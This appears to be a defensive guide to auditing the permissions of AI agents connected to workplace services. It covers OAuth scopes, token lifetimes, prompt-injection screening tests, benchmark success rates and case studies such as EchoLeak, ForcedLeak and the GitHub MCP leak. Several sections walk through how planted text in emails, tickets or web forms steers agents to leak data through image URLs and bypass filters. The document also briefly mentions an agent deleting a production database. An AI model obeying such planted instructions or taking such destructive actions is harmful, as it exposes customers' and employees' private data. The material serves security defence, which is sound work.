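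GitHub has two kinds of personal access token, fine-grained and classic. A fine-grained token can be limited to reading a repository's code and little else. A classic token needs the `repo` scope to read private code, and that scope also allows changes, so an agent given a classic token to review private code can also push code. Some companies still need classic tokens because, in 2025, GitHub's package registry accepted no other kind of personal access token.

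Salesforce has no read-only version of its `api` scope. If an agent should read customer records without changing them, the administrator has to connect it through a user account that can only read them. The inventory will show the same scope whether or not the account can change records. Atlassian's API tokens can also mislead, because one created without scopes permits everything its user can do. Zendesk's API tokens have no read-only setting.

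### Chosen files, channels and repositories

Google's best option for narrowing access to files is the scope `drive.file`, which covers only files the user opens or creates with the application. The user chooses existing files in a window called the Google Picker, which can also offer folders if the developer enables them. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad access to Drive if their features concern specific files. In desktop and mobile apps that use the Picker, Google does not allow developers to combine `drive.file` with any other scope. An agent that also reads mail will therefore hold two grants, and an administrator who looks at only one will underestimate what the agent can access.

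Google's Drive library lists no scope that only lets an application read chosen files. `drive.file` also lets it edit and delete them, and `drive.readonly` lets it read every file. Suppose the support agent only has to consult the refund policy. With `drive.file`, an attacker could rewrite the policy, and with `drive.readonly`, an attacker could read everything else the clerk can open. One workaround is to give the clerk view-only access to the policy, since the agent cannot exceed the clerk's rights.

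Gmail has no counterpart to `drive.file`, so an administrator cannot restrict a grant to one label or one correspondent. Some of Gmail's narrower scopes work only while a person is using an add-on inside Gmail, so they don't suit an agent that sorts mail overnight.

Microsoft offers finer control over files through what it calls Selected scopes. These now cover site collections, lists, folders and single files. An application gets access in three steps:

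1. An administrator consents to a scope such as `Sites.Selected` for the application.
2. Someone with sufficient rights gives the application a role on a particular site. The roles are read, write, owner and full control.
3. The application obtains a token that includes the scope and presents it when it asks for the site.

After the first step alone, the application has no access. `Sites.Selected` in the inventory could therefore mean no access, permission to read one site, or full control of 50, so the administrator has to check the roles on the sites themselves. An application with full control of a site deserves particular attention because it can also assign permissions on the lists and files in that site.

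Microsoft has resource-specific consent for Teams. In an example from Longo and colleagues, a person who owns two teams gives an application access to one without affecting the other.

Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how an administrator can give an application permission to read only certain mailboxes. But Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, adds these permissions to any that the application already has in Entra ID. Suppose the support agent has `Mail.Read` for the whole organisation in Entra ID, and an administrator then gives it `Mail.Read` for only the support mailbox in Exchange. The agent can still read all 200 of the organisation's mailboxes until somebody removes the Entra ID permission.

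Microsoft's test command can miss this mistake because it ignores permissions granted in Entra ID. It may report that the payroll officer's mailbox is out of scope even though the agent can read every message in it. The administrator should check Entra ID as well, and allow up to two hours for changes to take effect.

In Slack, a bot token can read a channel only after the bot has joined it, so the bot's channel list is a fairly good guide to what the token can read. But if the token also has the `channels:join` scope, the bot can add itself to any public channel, and only private channels it hasn't joined remain closed to it.

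A fine-grained GitHub token can cover selected repositories that belong to a single user or organisation. A classic token with the `repo` scope covers every repository its creator can access, including those of other organisations that allow classic tokens. A contractor's classic token could therefore give access to several clients' code.

Notion grants access by page, but access to a page includes all the pages below it. If an employee connects an agent to the support team's home page, the agent may get years of meeting notes along with the refund policy. Salesforce, Atlassian and Zendesk have no OAuth scope for particular customers, projects or tickets, so the only way to limit an agent to certain records is to restrict the account it acts through.

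### Whose permissions the credential carries

In Google Workspace, an ordinary OAuth grant of `gmail.modify` gives the agent access to the mailbox of the employee who consented. Under domain-wide delegation, the same scope can open every mailbox. The agent's software signs a request as a service account and names the user it wants to act for, and Google returns an access token for that user, limited to the approved scopes. The software can then repeat the request for other users. Only a super administrator can set up domain-wide delegation, according to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*.

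Delegation can also grant at least one scope that an employee's consent cannot. Google makes `gmail.settings.sharing`, which covers sensitive settings such as who can manage a user's mail, available only to service accounts with domain-wide delegation. The service account may also have rights outside Workspace, which the list of Workspace scopes doesn't show. By default, Google gives automatically created service accounts the Editor role, which lets them read and change everything in their Google Cloud project.

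In Microsoft 365, the equivalent distinction is between delegated and application permissions, and the same permission name can grant very different access depending on the type. Microsoft explains that a permission with no constraint at the end of its name, such as `Mail.Read`, normally covers only the signed-in user's own data, while `All` extends it. This holds for delegated permissions, but an application permission has no signed-in user, so `Mail.Read` gives access to every mailbox in the organisation. `Mail.Send` as an application permission lets the holder send mail as anybody. An administrator therefore has to check each permission's type before relying on its name.

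A delegated credential stays within its user's rights, but its reach grows when those rights grow, even if nobody changes the grant. When the clerk joins a new team and gains access to its files, so does the agent. An inventory made in January may therefore still list the right scopes in June but omit data the agent can now reach.

Slack's bot tokens belong to the application. The bot has its own name and list of channels in the workspace, and it keeps working after the employee who installed it leaves. A user token lets an application act as a particular person. Depending on the token's scopes, the application can read that person's private channels and direct messages, and post under their name. With the `search:read` scope, it can search everything they can see. A chief executive's user token could expose conversations about dismissals or a planned sale, which a bot in the support channel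 could not read.

A GitHub token lets an agent act as the person who created it, although a fine-grained token permits only part of what that person can do. A GitHub App has its own permissions. In Salesforce, an agent has the permissions of whichever user authorised it or of an account set aside for it. An administrator often connects the agent, and if they do so while signed in to their usual account, the agent can see every customer's records, as an administrator can.

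Notion's internal integrations have their own access, granted page by page. Notion's hosted MCP server signs in as a user and can reach whatever that user can. Two employees could therefore connect the same agent to the same workspace by these two routes and give it very different access.

Zendesk's API tokens are the broadest of the ordinary credentials in the comparison. A program that uses one also supplies the email address of the user it will act as, which can be any user in the account, including an administrator. Configuring the agent with a junior employee's address doesn't limit the token, because someone who steals it can use a different address. This matters for the running example because Zendesk is a customer support service, and an API token is an easy way to connect a support agent to it. An OAuth token for Zendesk is tied to one user and can have a narrow scope such as `tickets:read`.

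### How long the credential lasts

In Google Workspace, an agent usually keeps its access until its refresh token stops working. According to Google, the token generally lasts seven days if the application's project is still in testing and open to outside users. Google also allows each application 100 refresh tokens per user and cancels the oldest when the application obtains another. Unified.to, which sells software integrations, adds that Google can cancel a refresh token for inactivity. These rules do little to limit an agent that is out of testing and runs every day.

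An application that acts as itself in Microsoft 365 does not need a refresh token. Each access token lasts about an hour, but the application can keep requesting new ones until its own secret or certificate expires, which may be a year or more away.

Slack tokens do not expire unless the developer turns on rotation, after which they last 12 hours. Salesforce refresh tokens remain valid until someone revokes them, unless an administrator has set another policy. Notion's internal integration keys and Zendesk's API tokens also have no expiry date by default. Atlassian limits new API tokens to a year. An attacker can copy a customer database well within that time, so this limit is more useful for clearing away forgotten tokens than for limiting an attack.

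### Administrative functions

Some permissions, such as changing roles or adding secrets to other applications, let the holder of a credential obtain further permissions. If a credential has one of these, its current access understates what an attacker could eventually do with it. These permissions belong at the top of the review list, even if the agent has no tool that uses them.

Microsoft identifies `Directory.AccessAsUser.All` as the most powerful delegated permission in Microsoft 365, followed by `Directory.ReadWrite.All`. The first allows nearly every operation in Entra ID, within the limits of the user's own rights. In Google Workspace, the combination to look for is domain-wide delegation with a scope for managing users or groups, which lets the service account act as a super administrator.

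GitHub's classic scope `admin:org` permits changes to an organisation's members and teams, and Slack has `admin` scopes for its larger customers. In Salesforce and with unscoped Atlassian tokens, administrative access depends on whether the user is an administrator. Notion's ordinary API does not manage workspace settings.

Microsoft has gone furthest in treating agents as a special case. Its Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own kind of identity, to which administrators cannot grant certain permissions, such as `Directory.AccessAsUser.All` and permissions to manage all users, applications or roles. They also cannot assign it Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the directory.

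Microsoft's list of roles that agents may hold includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which makes it hard to accept its claim that agents cannot have write access or control across a whole tenant. The Exchange Administrator role, among others, can give applications access to mailboxes, so an agent with that role could open mailboxes that its original permissions did not cover.

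An independent test also found the blocks to be narrow. For Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a researcher tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities. Entra ID refused 97 and allowed 944. Many permissions are harmless, but the 944 included six Microsoft Graph permissions that Compass Security classes as dangerous. One of them, `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, allows much of what the blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All` does. The blocks also apply only to agent identities, so they don't cover agents connected as ordinary applications, as many were before Agent ID existed.

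In Agent ID, administrators create agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and an identity can inherit permissions through it. Compass Security found that inherited permissions do not appear when an administrator looks up the agent identity itself. An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows its agents to inherit it and the organisation has granted it to the blueprint's local copy in the tenant, so the administrator has to check both.

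The secrets and certificates also belong to the blueprint, and every agent identity created from it depends on them. Suppose a company uses one blueprint for its support agent, a payroll agent and a sales agent. Anyone who steals the blueprint's secret can sign in as any of the three, so the secret gives them the combined permissions of all three agents. The inventory should have an entry for the secret as well as one for each agent.

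## Judging whether an outsider can steer the agent

Whether an outsider can inject an agent depends on what the agent reads. A list of its permitted operations shows what it could do once injected.

### Who can write what the agent reads

An administrator should start with the agent's tools and ask, for each one that returns text, who could have written any part of that text. The support agent has two such tools. One reads messages, which anyone who knows the support address can send. The other looks up customers in the company's own database. If a form on the company's website feeds those records, an outsider can type an instruction into the "company name" field, and the agent will read it the next time it looks up that record.

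NIST, the US standards agency, names emails, websites and code repositories as sources of this risk, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds uploaded files and the responses of tools. In a SaaS workspace the usual channels are these:

| Content | Who can usually write it | Parts that are easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | Sender names, attachments, outside text quoted in a colleague's reply |
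| Calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the address, depending on the calendar's settings | The description and location |
| Support tickets | Customers, or anyone if the form is public | Older comments on the same ticket |
| Customer records | Staff, and anyone who fills in a web form that feeds them | Free-text fields such as a job title |
| Shared documents | Everyone with the right to edit or comment | Comments, and files that an outsider has shared with an employee |
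| Issues in a public code repository | Anyone with an account on the service | Proposed changes and the comments inside them |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Reviews, and text that a browser does not display |

A channel should be marked as untrusted if an outsider can write any part of it, because the agent reads all of it together. This includes a search tool if outsiders can write to even one document in its index. To get the agent to find a planted document, an attacker only has to fill it with words that employees are likely to search for.

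Outside text is harder to trace once it has been copied. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's support tickets and saves the summary in the staff handbook. Only staff can edit the handbook, but it may now contain a customer's words. Connectors are another source of outside text, since whoever maintains a connector writes the tool descriptions that the model reads before choosing a tool.

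### Why labelling the content is not enough

The host can put markers around an email to show that it is data, but the model has no built-in separation between data and instructions, so the email's words can still influence which tool the model calls.

A customer's words have to influence the support agent, or it would be useless. It chooses the label "refund" because a customer has asked for money back. The agent should probably comply if a customer asks for a message to go to billing instead of technical support, but not if the same customer asks it to look up a neighbour's account. Both requests are phrased as instructions and come from the same person through the same channel. To distinguish them, the agent has to judge what the company would want, and models sometimes judge wrongly.

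OpenAI's own tests suggest that models are worse at resisting outsiders than at resisting their users. TechRepublic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time when a user directly tried to override higher-priority instructions, and 3.77 per cent of the time when the instructions arrived in material from a tool, or roughly 75 times as often. The two sets of attacks may differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

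Attackers also exploit the markers' weakness by imitating real instructions. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI testing company Gray Swan, warns that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

### Two screening tests

An administrator with 40 agents to review can use two simple tests to decide which to examine first. The software developer Simon Willison proposed one of them, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An outsider's text can then get the agent to fetch private data and pass it on. Willison advises removing at least one of the three.

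The support agent has the first two, since it can look up customers and reads mail from strangers. It lacks the third because it has no tool for sending mail, although its OAuth grant permits sending, so it passes the test.

It could fail after a small change. A tool for replying to customers would complete the trifecta. So would a tool that fetches web pages, because an agent can put private data into the address it requests. Some chat windows load images from any address the model writes, which has the same effect. Labels could also leak information, though very slowly, if customers can see them on a tracking page.

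Meta published a broader test, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The support agent has all three, because labelling and moving messages changes the mailbox. It fails Meta's test, though it passes Willison's.

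If the company applied the rule strictly, an employee would have to approve every label, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. The rule applies equally to misplacing a message and deleting a customer record, since both are changes. Staff can move a misplaced message back to the right queue, so the company could reasonably let the agent label messages unsupervised and apply the rule to any more powerful tool it adds later.

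If the next tool deletes duplicate customer records, the agent still has no way to send data out, so the result of the trifecta test doesn't change. But a planted email could now make the agent delete the customer database. The Rule of Two catches this risk, but the trifecta test misses it because it tests only for data theft.

The Rule of Two also has gaps. A second agent might read questions from a public web form and update the company's help pages. It sees no private data, so it has only properties A and C, and the rule lets it run unsupervised. A planted question could make it publish a fraudster's phone number as the refund line. Willison raised this type of objection soon after Meta published the rule, arguing that untrusted input and the power to change things can be harmful together without any private data.

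An agent with only A and B can also cause harm through the people who rely on it. If it summarises tickets for a clerk, an injected summary might persuade the clerk to approve a refund. The limit to one session protects only to the extent that sessions are kept separate. An agent that saves notes in one session and reads them in another can carry an outsider's text into the later session, where it looks like the agent's own notes.

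Both tests concern planted instructions. The PocketOS agent that deleted a production database had read no hostile text, so neither test would have flagged it for planted instructions.

### How often attacks succeed

For years, developers mostly tested defences with fixed sets of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and rewrites the attack until it works. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

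Larger public tests followed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents without the agents' users noticing. Gray Swan designed it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

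A result like that can occur even when the success rate per attempt is low. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which attackers defeated all 50 of the agents tested but needed about 25 chats for each violation. The useful figures for someone choosing a model are the success rate and the number of tries it reflects.

Anthropic's models have improved on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which the attack comes through content instead of from the user. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. Against Claude Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time with one attempt and 5.5 per cent within 15. For Opus 5, the rates fell to 0.2 and 2.0 per cent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time,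 barely below the 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on that benchmark.

Google's newest models do about as well in outside tests. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's December 2026 results, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an Nvidia model with downloadable weights, was 94.3 per cent, so a company's choice of model greatly affects how easily an outsider can steer its agent.

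These attacks are only partly adaptive. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company collects attacks through public competitions, where people adjust to the models they are attacking, and runs its benchmarks on each new release. A new model may therefore mostly face attacks developed against other models, and a determined attacker who focused on it might do better.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play. The 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average per attack in OpenAI's indirect tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that the model's successor, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The other 2.87 per cent succeeded, so if the two tests are comparable, the success rate fell by about a quarter.

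Anthropic also reports results for attacks that adapt to the model. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes figures for coding agents from the Claude Fable 5 system card, with 200 attempts in each scenario. The attacks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8.

Attacks succeed much more often in some tests built around office work. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor plants attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 7.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, and 50.0 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. PromptArmor labels these results k = 5, which usually means five attempts or runs per case. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) report that each of eight models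 failed in most of 147 workplace scenarios.

PromptArmor and Alice, where Cohen and Segal work, both sell AI security, so they have an interest in finding attacks that work, just as a model's developer has an interest in reporting that few do. PromptArmor also advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. But the gap between 2 per cent and 10 per cent for the same model, Opus 5, is probably due more to differences in the tasks and attacks than to anyone's incentives. The gap is a reason to be wary of applying a general benchmark's rate to a particular agent.

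The developers' own documents are also hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the four big American labs' disclosures and found that Anthropic had used an outside benchmark and its own browser test, while OpenAI had used an internal test of connectors. Google split its safety information between a model card and a separate report, and Meta had no model card for a closed model.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

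The earlier calculation for 100 emails to the support agent was one case of a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2 per cent, it would be about 10 per cent over 50 attempts and 63 per cent over 500.

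The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which we can check against several published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's rates for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. The table compares the measured rates with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

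| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula always overestimates, and the error is largest with many attempts. For Opus 4.6, it predicts 78.6 per cent after eight attempts, but the actual figure reached that level only after 200.

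A likely reason is that the single-attempt rate averages easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average is 1 per cent, but 50 attempts succeed in only about 32 per cent of situations, rather than the 39 per cent expected if every situation had a 1 per cent rate. The figure can never exceed 50 per cent, however many attempts are made. A company's own agent is in one situation, not an average of many, so repeated attempts will work better than the published average suggests if that situation is weak, and worse if it is strong.

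Attempts also aren't independent when they are copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested the two versions with three kinds of attack absent from both collections.

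Training on the larger collection produced the weaker defence. In the worst case, attackers hijacked that version in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The test was small, and it was severe because the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks had already worked, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. They attribute it to attack tools, which tend to reuse a successful trick in new words. A supplier that says it tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks may therefore have tested it against only a handful of tricks. For the same reason, an attacker gains much less from rewording one failed email 50 times than from trying 50 different ideas.

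Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so p rises. The support agent sends no replies, which denies the attacker most of that feedback, but the attacker can practise on a different agent. Zou found that between 15 and 50 per cent of attacks that worked on one model also worked on another. An attacker could therefore make hundreds of attempts against a private copy of a similar agent and send the company only the email that worked, leaving one attempt in the company's logs.

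### What is on the public web

All the figures above come from tests of deliberate attacks, but most of the text an agent reads is harmless. In a 2026 study, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted instructions. Many of those they found were pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a site, or requests for AI tools to stay away. Few were malicious, and those were mostly crude, though they became more common between late 2025 and early 2026.

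This agrees with the low count of raw incidents in OWASP's data. It suggests that an agent that browses widely is unlikely to encounter a serious attack on any given page.

The study is much weaker evidence about the support agent. A web archive contains no private email, tickets or shared documents, and an attacker who wants one company's customer list would write to that company instead of planting text on a public page and waiting. The study also describes what attackers found worth doing at the time, and attacks become more worthwhile as more companies connect agents to valuable data.

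### Whether better models make permissions matter less

The case for relying on the model is stronger than it was a year ago. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. At a success rate of zero, repeated attempts achieve nothing, so a company might conclude that it can give such an agent a broad credential and stop worrying about outsiders.

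The zero depended on Auto Mode, a layer of safeguards that scans incoming content and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7 per cent, worse than the 0.93 per cent for Sonnet 5. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero in 129 would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

Anthropic commissioned a test of Auto Mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the testers reported no successful attacks after running 72 scenarios ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. This was one attack on one kind of agent, and it doesn't make the commissioned test worthless, but it shows how much the success rate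 can rise when a skilled person designs an attack for a particular target.

The retraining study found a similar but smaller gap. Its defence, PIPETTE, trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Help Net Security reports that off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries exploited up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak spots. The defence still looks worthwhile, since the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

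Better models reduce the expected damage, which is roughly the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the harm it would do. If a new model cuts that chance from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent, the expected damage from the same attackers falls by almost two-thirds. That may be enough protection when the worst outcome is a mislabelled message, but a 2 per cent chance of success for anyone willing to make 15 attempts is still too high if the company could lose every customer record. Cutting the agent's permissions would reduce the harm whatever the model does.

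The company may also not control which model the agent uses. The vendor might switch the support agent to a cheaper one, and the published rates range from about 2 per cent to over 90. A restriction on the credential would still apply after that change. It would also limit the harm from theft and ordinary mistakes, which resistance to injection does not.

The support agent reads text from anyone, so the company should assume that a persistent outsider will eventually steer it. With the agent's present tools, the harm would be small, and the company can accept that risk for now. Before adding a tool that can send or delete data, or run code, the company should estimate the damage, assuming an attack succeeds.

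## What injected agents have done with workspace access

Since 2025, researchers have steered agents connected to most of the large workspace services. Their reports show which permissions an injected agent used, and so which ones a company could have withheld. All five attacks in this table are demonstrations by researchers.

| Service and year | Where the text entered | What the agent could reach | How data left | Would a narrower credential have helped? |
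|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase database, 2025 | A support ticket | Every table | A message on the same ticket | Yes |
| GitHub, 2025 | An issue in a public repository | The user's private repositories | A public pull request | Yes, if the task didn't need private code |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 (ForcedLeak) | A form on a website | Records of potential customers | The address of an image | Partly |
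| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 (EchoLeak) | An email | Everything its user could read | The address of an image | Very little |
| Manus with Gmail, 2026 | An email | Mail, and a server that runs code | No data left | Not against the running of code |

### Credentials that were too broad

Supabase is a database hosting service. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from General Analysis in which a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. An attacker has planted instructions in one of the tickets. The agent follows them, copying private data from elsewhere in the database into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

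Pomerium, which sells access-control software, compares the permissions of the attacker, the support workers and the agent. The attacker used a public form that only let customers create their own tickets and messages. Support workers could read and reply to tickets but could not open sensitive tables. The agent connected with Supabase's `service_role` key, which can run any query on any table, so it had far more access than the support workers.

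General Analysis says the key bypasses row-level security, the database feature that decides which rows each account may read or change. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that the agent's connector does not bypass these protections, although it may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both statements are accurate, since the database enforced its rules, but those rules exempt this key and so did not stop the customers' data from leaking.

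If the agent had connected with a support worker's permissions, it could not have read the sensitive tables, whatever the ticket contained. It could still have copied one customer's ticket into another's, but that is a much smaller leak. Supabase's read-only mode would have prevented the agent from writing to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, because the agent can read private data and might expose it another way. Supabase's option to limit the agent to one project would not have helped, because the tickets and the private data were in the same project.

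Supabase had already tried to make the agent more resistant to injection. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and tested the wrapping on weaker models that were easier to fool. Supabase concedes that this reduced the risk without removing it, and now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data. That is good advice for someone building an app, who can use made-up customer data, but it doesn't help a company whose support agent has to look up real customers, which has to limit what the agent's key can access instead.

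For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so they planted a prompt injection in one. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

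The agent could open the private repositories because GitHub's connector uses the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. With a fine-grained token for the Pac-Man repository alone, the agent would have had no private data to publish. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

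GitHub could not fix this by patching the connector, which worked as designed. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but finds ordinary token permissions too rigid and promotes its own product, which can stop an agent from touching more than one repository per session. Such a rule is needed because a developer may want the same agent to work on private code and public issues at different times, and a single token for both jobs has to cover both repositories. But the rule restricts only the agent, so someone who stole the token could ignore it. Using a separate token for each repository would be harder to manage but would protect against both a compromised agent and a stolen token.

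### ForcedLeak and the records an agent needs

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies run agents on their customer records. In 2025 the security company Noma Security showed that an outsider could inject instructions into one of these agents through Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves each submission of a form on a company's website as a "lead", the record of a potential customer. The attacker writes the instructions into the form. When an employee later asks the agent about that lead, it carries out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, according to The Hacker News (2025).

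In *ForcedLeak*, Willison identifies the stolen data as the email addresses of the company's leads. The agent put them in an image's URL, so that loading the image would send them to the attacker. Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired and which an outsider could take over.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Both fixes were in place by 8 September 2025, more than two weeks before the flaw became public, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Companies were also advised to check their existing leads for unusual submissions, since text planted before the fix would still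 be in the database.

Whether a narrower credential would have helped depends on the agent's job. An agent that answers questions about one lead at a time does not need other leads' email addresses, but one that counts this month's leads or finds duplicates has to read them all. Salesforce's scopes cannot restrict access to particular customers, so the company has to set any limit on the agent's account. For an agent that counts leads or finds duplicates, that limit could hide fields such as email addresses but not whole records.

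### Assistants that need to read everything

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the mail and files they can open. Its access is delegated, and it cannot send email by itself. By the standards of the Supabase case this is a restrained design. Researchers at Aim Security nevertheless found a way to steal data through it, which they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

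1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the wording got past it.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant text, finds the attacker's email among the results and adds it to the prompt along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and writes sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
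4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's chat window tries to load it at once. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received, and the attacker routed the request through it.

The employee never had to open the email or click a link, and would have seen at most a broken image. The planted text also kept Copilot from citing the email.

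Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing its servers in May and published an advisory in June. It found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that thousands of companies were using the affected product, not that the attack had a known victim.

Narrower OAuth scopes would have done little here, because Copilot has to read mail and files to do what companies buy it for. Reddy and Gujral classify one step as a breach of least privilege, but they are referring to Copilot mixing an outsider's email with internal documents, which no scope controls. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in some situations. The drawback is that an employee may well want an answer that draws on a customer's email.

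A company can also reduce what its employees can open. If everyone can read an old folder of salary letters, an email containing a prompt injection could extract them through any employee who uses Copilot. Restricting the folder to the payroll team would limit the attack to that team's accounts, without making Copilot less useful to employees who don't need the letters.

Closing one exit at a time has not worked well. In December 2026 the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, published three new ways to steal data from Copilot with an email, which they call ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a different exit for each:

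- Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched an image whose address contained the data.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with an address in it, and Microsoft's own background software opened the address.
- Copilot ran a program in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that was supposed to have no access to outside servers but could reach one.

Microsoft patched all three vulnerabilities between September and November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers. But in each case, as with EchoLeak, Copilot had failed to distinguish an outsider's text from its user's instructions, and it could still read everything the employee could. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made".

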